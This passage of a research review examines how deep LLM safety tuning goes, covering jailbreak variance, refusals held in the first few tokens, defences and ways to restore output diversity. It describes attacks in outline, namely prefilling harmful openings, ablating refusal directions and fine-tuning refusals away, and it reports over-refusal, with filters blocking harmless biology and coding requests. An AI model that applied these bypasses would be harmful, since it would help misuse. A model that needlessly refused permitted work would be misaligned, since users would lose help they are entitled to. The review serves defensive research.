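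The pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the variation between models in how often jailbreaks succeeded overall, the particular pretraining run for 32% and the order of the tuning examples for 19%, although all three estimates are imprecise. These shares leave out the effect of safety training itself, because every model had it. The study is therefore compatible with Huang and Cai's finding that tuning largely determined which answers a model changed under pressure from a user. Huang and Cai compared models with different tuning, while Chang and colleagues deliberately kept the tuning almost constant.

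A list of jailbreaks that fail on one tuned model is therefore poor evidence about a model from a new pretraining run, even if the developer repeats the whole recipe. Larger models might be more consistent, but the gap was about as large at one billion parameters as at 150 and 300 million, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear soon.

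## How deep does the resistance go, and what does it cost?

A tuned model's refusals depend heavily on a few internal mechanisms and on the first few tokens of its answer. On harmful requests, its token probabilities differ from the base model's mainly at those early positions. Tuning gives much less protection once an answer is past those tokens.

### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their chat versions on 330 harmful instructions, using GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was harmful. The chat models' refusals were very uniform. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

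The researchers then supplied similar opening words to the base models and let them continue. The table shows how often the result was harmful.

| Opening words supplied | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without such help, the chat versions gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time. Five words were enough to make a base model look about as safe as its tuned version. A base model learns in pretraining that text opening with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. Tuning could produce most of the measured safety just by making a few opening words more likely.

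To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 had written. At each position $k$, they gave both models the request $x$ and the answer up to that point, $y_{<k}$, and calculated the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token:

$$D_k=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

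Suppose the base model starts a refusal 5% of the time and an answer 95% of the time, while the tuned model starts a refusal 99% of the time. The divergence at the first token is about 2.9. Suppose also that, later in the harmful answer, the base model gives the next word a 90% probability, the tuned model gives it 85%, and both give the remainder to a single other word. The divergence there is only 0.01.

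In both families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in answers to ordinary questions, so part of the early difference is probably general assistant style. The small difference at later tokens matters more for safety, because it means a tuned model continues a harmful answer much as its base model would. Llama's chat version produced harmful output 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

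The usual training methods do little to teach a model anything deeper. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that training could correct. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the later tokens of a refusal teach the model little, because the earlier ones make them easy to predict. If the opening token has a probability of 5%, its loss is 3.0. If a later token has a probability of 95%, its loss is 0.05, so training on it changes the model very little.

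Shallow changes are also easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama's chat version on harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and its probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. They then added a penalty that kept the model's probabilities close to the original's, mainly for the first five tokens. After complete fine-tuning runs, the rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. Even fine-tuning on harmless conversation summaries raised the rate to 23.4%, and the penalty reduced this to 3.2% with almost no loss in summary quality. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use such a penalty, but someone who has the weights can leave it out.

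### Teaching a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train on the missing kind of example: a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. If $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and $r$ is the refusal, the training minimises

$$-\log\pi(r\mid x,h_{\le k})$$

Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was between 1 and 100. They fine-tuned Llama's chat version on 256 of these examples. To preserve the model's normal behaviour, they also included harmless instructions that the original model had answered. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this fine-tuning.

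| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised prompts, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised prompts, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's win rate against text-davinci-003 on ordinary requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The first two tests closely resemble the new training examples, so the other four are better evidence of general resistance. Results on those four also improved, although optimised prompts still worked almost one time in five. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but "not sufficient on its own".

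Later work suggests that the depth of resistance is a matter of degree. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how far training reduced the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, baseline training reduced it by an average of 3.3, and a staged curriculum by 9.0. In natural logarithms, a reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and a reduction of 9.0 about 8,000 times. The baseline training therefore had some effect deep into the answer, though evidently too little to stop many harmful continuations.

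A model's activations may also still indicate that an answer is harmful while the model is writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this information was easy to read when the markers that open the assistant's turn were inserted partway through the answer, but much less clear at the answer's own tokens. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that models can stop refusing harmful requests without losing the ability to recognise them.

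*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. The effect of safety training then spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision, instead of being concentrated in the first words of a refusal. Overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, so safety still depends heavily on one early commitment.

### Where safety training falls short

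Tuning rewards a model both for helping and for refusing, and many requests give it some reason to do either. A jailbreak can succeed by making the helpful answer seem appropriate. Safety training also covers far fewer situations than the model can handle. Pretraining teaches the model many languages, formats and specialist subjects, and the model may follow a request that combines these in a way unlike any safety example.

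Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights but have different safeguards, describes two kinds of failure. The model sometimes refused an explicit request and then gave related practical detail to reduce harm. In long conversations, it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, or accepted a claim that a request was academic. On child safety, the model alone gave harmless responses to 99.9% of single harmful requests, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of long test conversations. The two tests use different grading, but the gap suggests that single-request tests overstate the model's safety.

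### Refusal that rests on several mechanisms

If one refusal direction controls most refusals, an attack that suppresses it defeats those refusals. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call such models *fail-open* because losing one internal feature is enough to stop a refusal, even though several may contribute to it. All six kinds of jailbreak they tested weakened the same direction, by up to 83%. A *fail-closed* model would still refuse when one mechanism was suppressed, because the others would keep working.

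Their training method repeats three steps for ten rounds:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove this direction and all those from earlier rounds from the activations at every layer.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests without those directions, while keeping its normal answers to 4,700 harmless requests close to the original model's.

If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, the second step replaces each activation vector $h$ with

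$$h-QQ^{\top}h$$

The model can't use the old directions during this training, so it has to base its refusals on something else.

Coalson and Hong applied the method to five tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and compared it with four other defences. One trains models on answers that turn back to refusal, as Qi and colleagues did. CAT trains models to withstand disturbances to their embeddings, LAT trains them to withstand disturbances to their internal activations, and DeepRefusal trains them to refuse when a single refusal direction is missing. The table averages the results over the five models. "Sensitive-sounding" requests are harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, and the last column shows conversation quality out of 10.

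| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Sensitive-sounding requests answered | Ordinary requests answered | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 92.4% | 98.4% | 6.6 |
| Turning back to refusal | 11.1% | 58.8% | 96.8% | 4.9 |
| CAT | 4.5% | 46.4% | 94.7% | 5.6 |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61.2% | 94.0% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 94.2% | 5.8 |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 79.6% | 97.5% | 6.3 |

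The fail-closed models resisted attacks about as well as the LAT models, with no statistically significant difference between them. Their main advantage was that they remained more useful. Their average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell from 63.4% before the training to 62.9% after it.

Coalson and Hong report that the models answered 88.5% of harmless requests overall, but this combined figure hides most of the increase in refusals. Refusals of harmless requests that sound sensitive rose from about 8% to 20%. This was still the best result of any defence, although the test had only 50 such requests and the fail-closed training had included 200 others from the same collection.

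The average for turning back to refusal is also a little misleading, because attacks still succeeded 39.6% of the time on Gemma 2 9B after that training, compared with 4.0% on the other four models. The fail-closed method also had a weakness on Gemma 2 9B, where one of the six attacks succeeded 21.5% of the time.

Tests on Llama 3 8B support the idea of independent mechanisms. Removing all ten directions from the fail-closed model raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a version that had lost one direction at a time during training, the rate rose to 97%. However, the last five directions were barely active on harmful requests, so the model must partly rely on something that this method of finding directions doesn't detect. Attackers who understood that mechanism might be able to suppress it too.

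### Needless refusals and filters

Commercial models now refuse very few harmless requests by themselves. Anthropic tested its models on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with its production filters switched off. It reports results for the models alone and with the system prompt, the standing instructions they receive on Anthropic's own chat site.

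| Model | Harmless response to harmful requests, alone | With system prompt | Harmless requests refused, alone | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For Fable 5.1, the system prompt reduced harmful responses from 5.3% to 0.5% and raised needless refusals from none to about one in 300. These were plain requests, so the figures measure ordinary refusal more than resistance to a determined attacker. Borderline requests can be harder to get right. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

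Filters cause many more interruptions. In Fable 5.1, a small classifier reads the model's activations and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block it. A weaker Claude model usually answers the blocked requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Fable 5, with its filters on, refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of long assignments, and nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. Some of those questions may have been in areas Anthropic meant to restrict. But Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly to spare harmless questions. However, Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier for the same model flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

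A model can become more resistant to jailbreaks without refusing more harmless requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The company attributes Astra's greater jailbreak resistance partly to new safety training in the model itself. It says this training also lets Astra apply stricter limits to users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, so other users need not face the same limits.

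### How resistant are deployed systems?

Outside tests usually measure the model and its filters together. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test Fable 5.1, and its testers spent about 74 hours trying to obtain working cyberattacks. They got none from Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions they completed one with help from a less capable model. An automated attacker from another company, Gray Swan, obtained useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. These results show that the whole system is hard to misuse for cyberattacks, but they don't show how much of the resistance comes from tuning.

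The same difficulty applies to the best-known sign of progress, a comparison in AISI's December 2025 report of two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many biological misuse requests on the earlier system, and more than seven hours on the later one. AISI attributes such progress to extra monitoring and faster repairs as well as to safety training. Other kinds of harmful request often got past the safeguards much more easily. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

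Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off the filters around it, leaving only the model's own refusals, and AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove those too. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded.

### Building safety into the base model

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the base model. AISI describes early evidence that removing certain harmful sources from the training data can prevent a model from learning harmful capabilities while preserving benign ones. But it says it is unclear how precise or effective this is in practice.

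A model trained to refuse to explain a dangerous laboratory method may still retain the information, so a jailbreak can bring it out. Filtering the training data can keep the model from learning the method at all, so removing its refusals would not expose it. Filtering probably works best for specialised knowledge that appears in few documents. It would do little to prevent threatening letters, which require only ordinary skill with language, and a model with a search tool might find the missing information elsewhere.

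Removing offensive text is different from removing dangerous knowledge. The experiment with 4chan posts suggested that a base model may need some exposure to bad text to represent it clearly. Adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text, as in *Beyond Safe Data*, changes what the model tends to write but doesn't necessarily remove what it knows, so later fine-tuning might reverse the effect.

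Like instruction data in mid-training, filtered data and added safety text make tuning seem to contribute less, even if the finished assistant is safer.

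## Can variety be kept without giving up the gains?

The tuning that makes models useful and harder to misuse also narrows their output, so restoring variety could undo some of the benefits. Researchers have tried changing the prompt, the way a program picks each word, and the training itself.

### Why a higher temperature does little

Raising the temperature adds variety but also errors, because it applies equally at every point in the text. Suppose a tuned model introduces a heroine and gives the name Elara a 99% chance, while 100 other names share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 2, one of the other names appears about half the time. But at many other points, only one next word makes sense. If the model gives that word a 99% chance and 100 wrong words share the rest equally, the same temperature produces a wrong word about half the time.

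Springer and colleagues trained fine-tuned models whose stories got worse at higher temperatures and, beyond a certain point, did not become more varied. Wang and colleagues report that a higher temperature reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics without adding meaningful variety.

### Asking for several answers at once

A tuned model can often describe a range of answers that it would almost never produce in separate calls. Zhang and colleagues use this in a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling. They ask the model for five answers, each with a probability, and tell it to sample them from the full range of possible answers. In a variant, they ask only for answers with a probability below 10%. A model told repeatedly to "Tell me a joke about coffee" tends to give the same joke, but its likeliest reply to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a varied set.

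The table shows the average embedding distance between 30 answers to each prompt, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the models tested.

| Task | One answer per call | List of five | Verbalized Sampling | Verbalized Sampling, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

Asking for a plain list of five responses, without probabilities, accounts for 59% to 89% of the gain from standard Verbalized Sampling. In human ratings, lists accounted for a smaller share of the gain for poems and stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of poems scored 1.90 with single answers, 2.07 with lists and 2.39 with Verbalized Sampling. Pairs of stories scored 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06. For jokes, lists produced nearly all of the gain. The raters judged only 30 pairs per method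 and task, all from a single model for each task.

The standard version also lowers quality. In a comparison of four models, an automatic judge's scores fell by 4.3 points for the two smaller models and 2.7 for the two larger ones. Asking the model to reason first removed the loss. The effect varies between models. Scores for jokes fell from 84.3 to 76.4 with Llama 3.1 70B but stayed level with Claude 4 Sonnet.

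Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the base model's variety Verbalized Sampling recovers, using the poetry task at each training stage of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The base model scored 45.4. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO, but with Verbalized Sampling it stayed around 30 throughout. After DPO, the score with Verbalized Sampling was therefore about two thirds of the base model's, compared with less than a quarter for ordinary prompts. Some of the base model's variety probably comes from poems that nobody would want, so it may not be worth recovering all of it.

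Verbalized Sampling also works on questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state". On average, a hundred ordinary answers covered 10% of the right answers, a hundred from lists covered 64%, and a hundred from Verbalized Sampling covered 67%. The share of answers that were correct fell from 100% to 96%.

Zhang and colleagues report no loss of safety or factual accuracy in their tests when they asked models for unlikely answers. Such requests could have weakened refusals, since a refusal is normally the most likely answer to a harmful request.

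### Letting the base model write some of the words

Wang and colleagues' system, whose answers annotators usually judged more creative than the tuned model's, runs a base model and its tuned version side by side. The rule that worked best has two steps:

1. If the tuned model's likeliest next token is punctuation or formatting, take the token from the tuned model.
2. Otherwise, take it from the base model if the base model's own likeliest token has a probability below a threshold $\gamma$, and from the tuned model if not.

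When the base model is unsure what comes next, many continuations are probably reasonable, so this is a good place to vary the text. Raising $\gamma$ makes the base model write more of the words. The system switches models only between words, because the two models might divide a word into tokens differently.

Wang and colleagues plotted variety against quality over a range of settings and measured the area under each curve. A larger area means better trade-offs overall. The table gives the results on NoveltyBench, averaged over many measures of variety and quality.

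| System | Area |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.142 |
| Tuned model alone | 0.200 |
| Two tuned models, best rule | 0.014 |
| Base and tuned, switching at random | 0.451 |
| Base and tuned, best rule | 0.474 |

The poor result for two tuned models suggests that the variety comes from the base model. Random switching did nearly as well as the best rule, so most of the benefit seems to come from including the base model at all. The rule matters more for variety in meaning, where it supplied 31% of the best trade-offs among the switching rules compared, against 17% for random switching.

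The method needs both models in memory and access to the base model's probabilities, so it can't be used with commercial models whose base versions are private. At high thresholds, answers also tend to end too early.

On IFEval and GSM8K, the combined system gave more varied answers than the tuned model at matched scores, so the extra variety need not weaken instruction-following. The main text reports no test of refusals, which is a serious gap because the base model contributes most at the start of an answer, where refusals begin. Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2's chat version often continued a harmful answer when given its first five tokens. A base model that supplied those tokens could therefore lead the tuned model to produce harmful answers despite its safety training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more variety might amplify harmful output, and they recommend standard content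 filters.

### Changing supervised fine-tuning

Ordinary SFT raises the probability of the word in the example and lowers that of every alternative, and its loss keeps pushing in that direction until the word's probability reaches 100%. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different loss, GEM, which lowers the likeliest alternatives more than ordinary SFT does and the rare ones less. Suppose a model gives "tea" a probability of 40%, "juice" 30%, "coffee" 20% and "milk" 10%, and the word in the example is "coffee". An ordinary training step lowers the scores for "tea", "juice" and "milk" in the proportions 40, 30 and 10. At the setting used in the main experiments, GEM lowers them in the proportions 46, 31 and 6.

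If $p$ is the distribution of answers in the data, the ideal result of this training is

$$f^*(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)^{\beta}$$

with $\beta$ set to 0.7 in the experiments (this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty). That is the temperature formula with $T=1/0.7$, or about 1.4. In theory, then, GEM builds a somewhat higher temperature into the weights, and part of its effect might be available from the sampling setting alone.

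Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with the GEM loss and with the ordinary loss. The entropy of the output was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with the ordinary loss, yet the two models did about equally well on single attempts at coding problems (32.6% and 32.7%). With 100 attempts, the GEM model solved 82.5% of the problems and the other solved 75.5%. The GEM model also seems to have kept more of what it learned in pretraining, since its average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 for the other model.

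Springer and colleagues separate the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it. During pretraining, they put short tags before each passage, giving its topic, setting, characters and so on. The fine-tuning examples contain tags too, but the loss ignores them. Fine-tuning thus teaches the model to write a good answer for given tags without teaching it which tags to choose. A user's prompt then leads the model to write its own tags, followed by the answer. In symbols, the aim is

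$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

where $z$ is a set of tags, $R$ is the choice of tags learned in pretraining and $Q$ is the way of answering learned in tuning.

On the entropy measure for stories, the 2.5-billion-parameter base model scored 8.56, the ordinary SFT version 6.88 and the tagged version 8.30, so tagging closed about 85% of the gap between the base model and ordinary SFT. It closed less of the gap in the two smaller models, 73% at 0.6 billion parameters and 56% at 1 billion. Accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT on average.

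But the tags have to be there from pretraining. When the researchers added them only in fine-tuning, variety stayed close to that of ordinary SFT, so the method in this form can't be applied to an existing base model. The models were also small, and some of their varied stories make little sense. One begins with a soaring crime rate "followed by a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field".

The tags also helped when the fine-tuning stories covered fewer topics. The tagged model's output lost much less variety than that of the model trained with ordinary SFT.

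In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) trained a single model to imitate the switching between base and tuned models. They used Wang and colleagues' system to write three answers to each of 4,000 writing prompts, then put special markers around the parts that came from the base model and the places where the two models gave nearly the same probability. They then fine-tuned the tuned model on these 12,000 answers. The resulting model inserts the markers itself and no longer needs the base model. The table gives the results for stories by Llama 3.1 8B.

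| Measure | Tuned model | CreativeInstruct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.309 | 0.458 | +48% |
| Vendi score | 2.91 | 4.75 | +63% |
| Difference in plot structure | 0.366 | 0.545 | +49% |
| Relevance to the prompt (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.39 | −15% |
| Writing quality (out of 10) | 5.93 | 6.65 | +12% |

To compare plot structure, a language model reduces each story to a graph of characters, places and events, then estimates how many changes would turn one graph into another. The paper reports a 63% gain in structural variety, but its scores imply 49%. The 63% figure matches the rise in the Vendi score.

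Much of the gain comes from the training text. A version trained on the same answers without the markers reached an embedding distance of 0.444, though its writing quality was lower, at 5.85. The method didn't help every model equally. Qwen3 32B became more varied on most measures, but its writing quality fell from 7.39 to 6.32.

Three annotators compared sets of five short stories on 50 topics. They judged CreativeInstruct's set more creative 70.3% of the time, but more diverse only 57.4% of the time, which could be due to chance. They agreed on quality less often than chance would predict, so Sahu and colleagues left out those judgements.

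In the study, the switching system that wrote the training text produced less varied stories than the ordinary tuned Llama (0.255 against 0.309), which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' findings. CreativeInstruct's lead over the switching system may therefore be partly due to that system's settings.

### Changing the reward

With a KL penalty, the ideal trained model gives two answers equal probability only if the difference in their rewards exactly offsets the difference in their original probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards to meet this condition, in a method they call MARA. For every good answer $y$, the reward becomes

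$$r'(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where $z$ is another good answer that the reference model finds likely. Take the familiar joke with an original probability of 30% and the fresher one with 10%. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the familiar joke earns 1.0, the fresher joke now earns 1.11, and the ideal model tells both equally often. Answers that are not good keep their ordinary rewards.

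GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in language models, on tasks with and without checkable answers, and in a model that designs molecules. The method depends on a reliable reward, because a strange answer that the reward model wrongly scores as good would get an especially large bonus for being rare.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Darling, a method that rewards variety directly. It generates eight answers to each prompt and uses a classifier trained on human judgements to identify which ones mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by the share of the other seven that differ from it. An answer of quality 0.9 that differs from only two others gets 0.9 × 2/7 = 0.26, while one of quality 0.7 that differs from all seven gets 0.7.

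The table compares Darling with reinforcement learning for quality alone. Both started from tuned Llama models.

| Model | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Creative-writing rating | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Quality reward only | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| Quality reward only | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
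| Darling | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

Darling also leaves out a scaling step in the standard algorithm. With the quality reward alone, this change raised the smaller model's win rate to 52.6%, so the diversity reward accounts for less than half of Darling's lead in quality. It accounts for nearly all of the increase in variety, since training with only the quality reward and no scaling step gave just 2.28 distinct answers.

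The diversity measure also matters. When the researchers rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of differences in meaning, models often earned the reward on math problems by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

For competition mathematics, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models directly, using a separate classifier for mathematical solutions. The 4-billion-parameter base model solved 50.2% of the problems within 128 attempts, compared with 53.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 61.0% after Darling. Single-attempt accuracy also rose, from 14.3% to 23.4% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 26.9% with Darling. Yue and colleagues had found that base models outperformed their reinforcement-learning-trained versions when given many attempts, so these results are good evidence that the loss of rare solutions depends on the reward and training method.

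### What the remedies recover

Variety, originality and calibration can change separately. In an experiment by Schapiro and colleagues, strengthening certain weights clearly raised people's ratings for originality, but it reduced the similarity among a model's own answers by only 2.4% on unusual uses for objects and 5.5% on ideas for game-show challenges. It also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 3.1 percentage points. When the researchers tried to spare the weights that mattered for MMLU, the score fell by a further 0.7 points.

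The table shows what people judged and which other abilities the researchers tested. It leaves out MARA, whose published summary mentions neither human ratings nor a test of refusals.

| Remedy | What people judged | Other abilities tested |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Sampling | Variety | Factual accuracy, safety |
| Base and tuned together | Variety, quality, creativity | Exact instructions, mathematics |
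| Strengthened weights | Originality, surprise, usefulness, creativity | General knowledge |
| GEM | None | Chat, code, general benchmarks |
| Tags from pretraining | None | Knowledge, reasoning, mathematics |
| CreativeInstruct | Variety, creativity | Mathematics |
| Darling | None | Chat, mathematics |

Most of the evidence is about variety across samples. The tests of creativity compared modified models with ordinary tuned ones, so they don't show whether any modified model matches the originality readers saw in the base model's best poems.

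None of these results shows that calibration was recovered. Verbalized Sampling comes closest, because its stated probabilities for US states were close to how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. But how often an answer appears in text is different from its chance of being right. MARA has a different goal and tries to make all good answers equally likely. That would suit brainstorming but not a simulated opinion survey, where some answers should be more common than others.

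Only Wang and colleagues tested whether models follow instructions exactly. The evidence for Darling is mostly win rates from automatic judges. On a set of hard prompts, Darling scored slightly below the quality-only model (31.1% against 33.9%), but the difference was within the margin of error.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns refusals. Only the Verbalized Sampling paper mentions a safety test in its main text, and that method leaves the weights unchanged. The training methods carry more risk because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as Qi and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on conversation summaries. CreativeInstruct fine-tunes a finished assistant on text partly written by a base model. With Springer and colleagues' tags, what an answer is about depends on pretraining, and declining a request is partly a choice about what the answer will be about. Testing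 models on an existing set of harmful requests before and after applying each method would show whether these risks are real.
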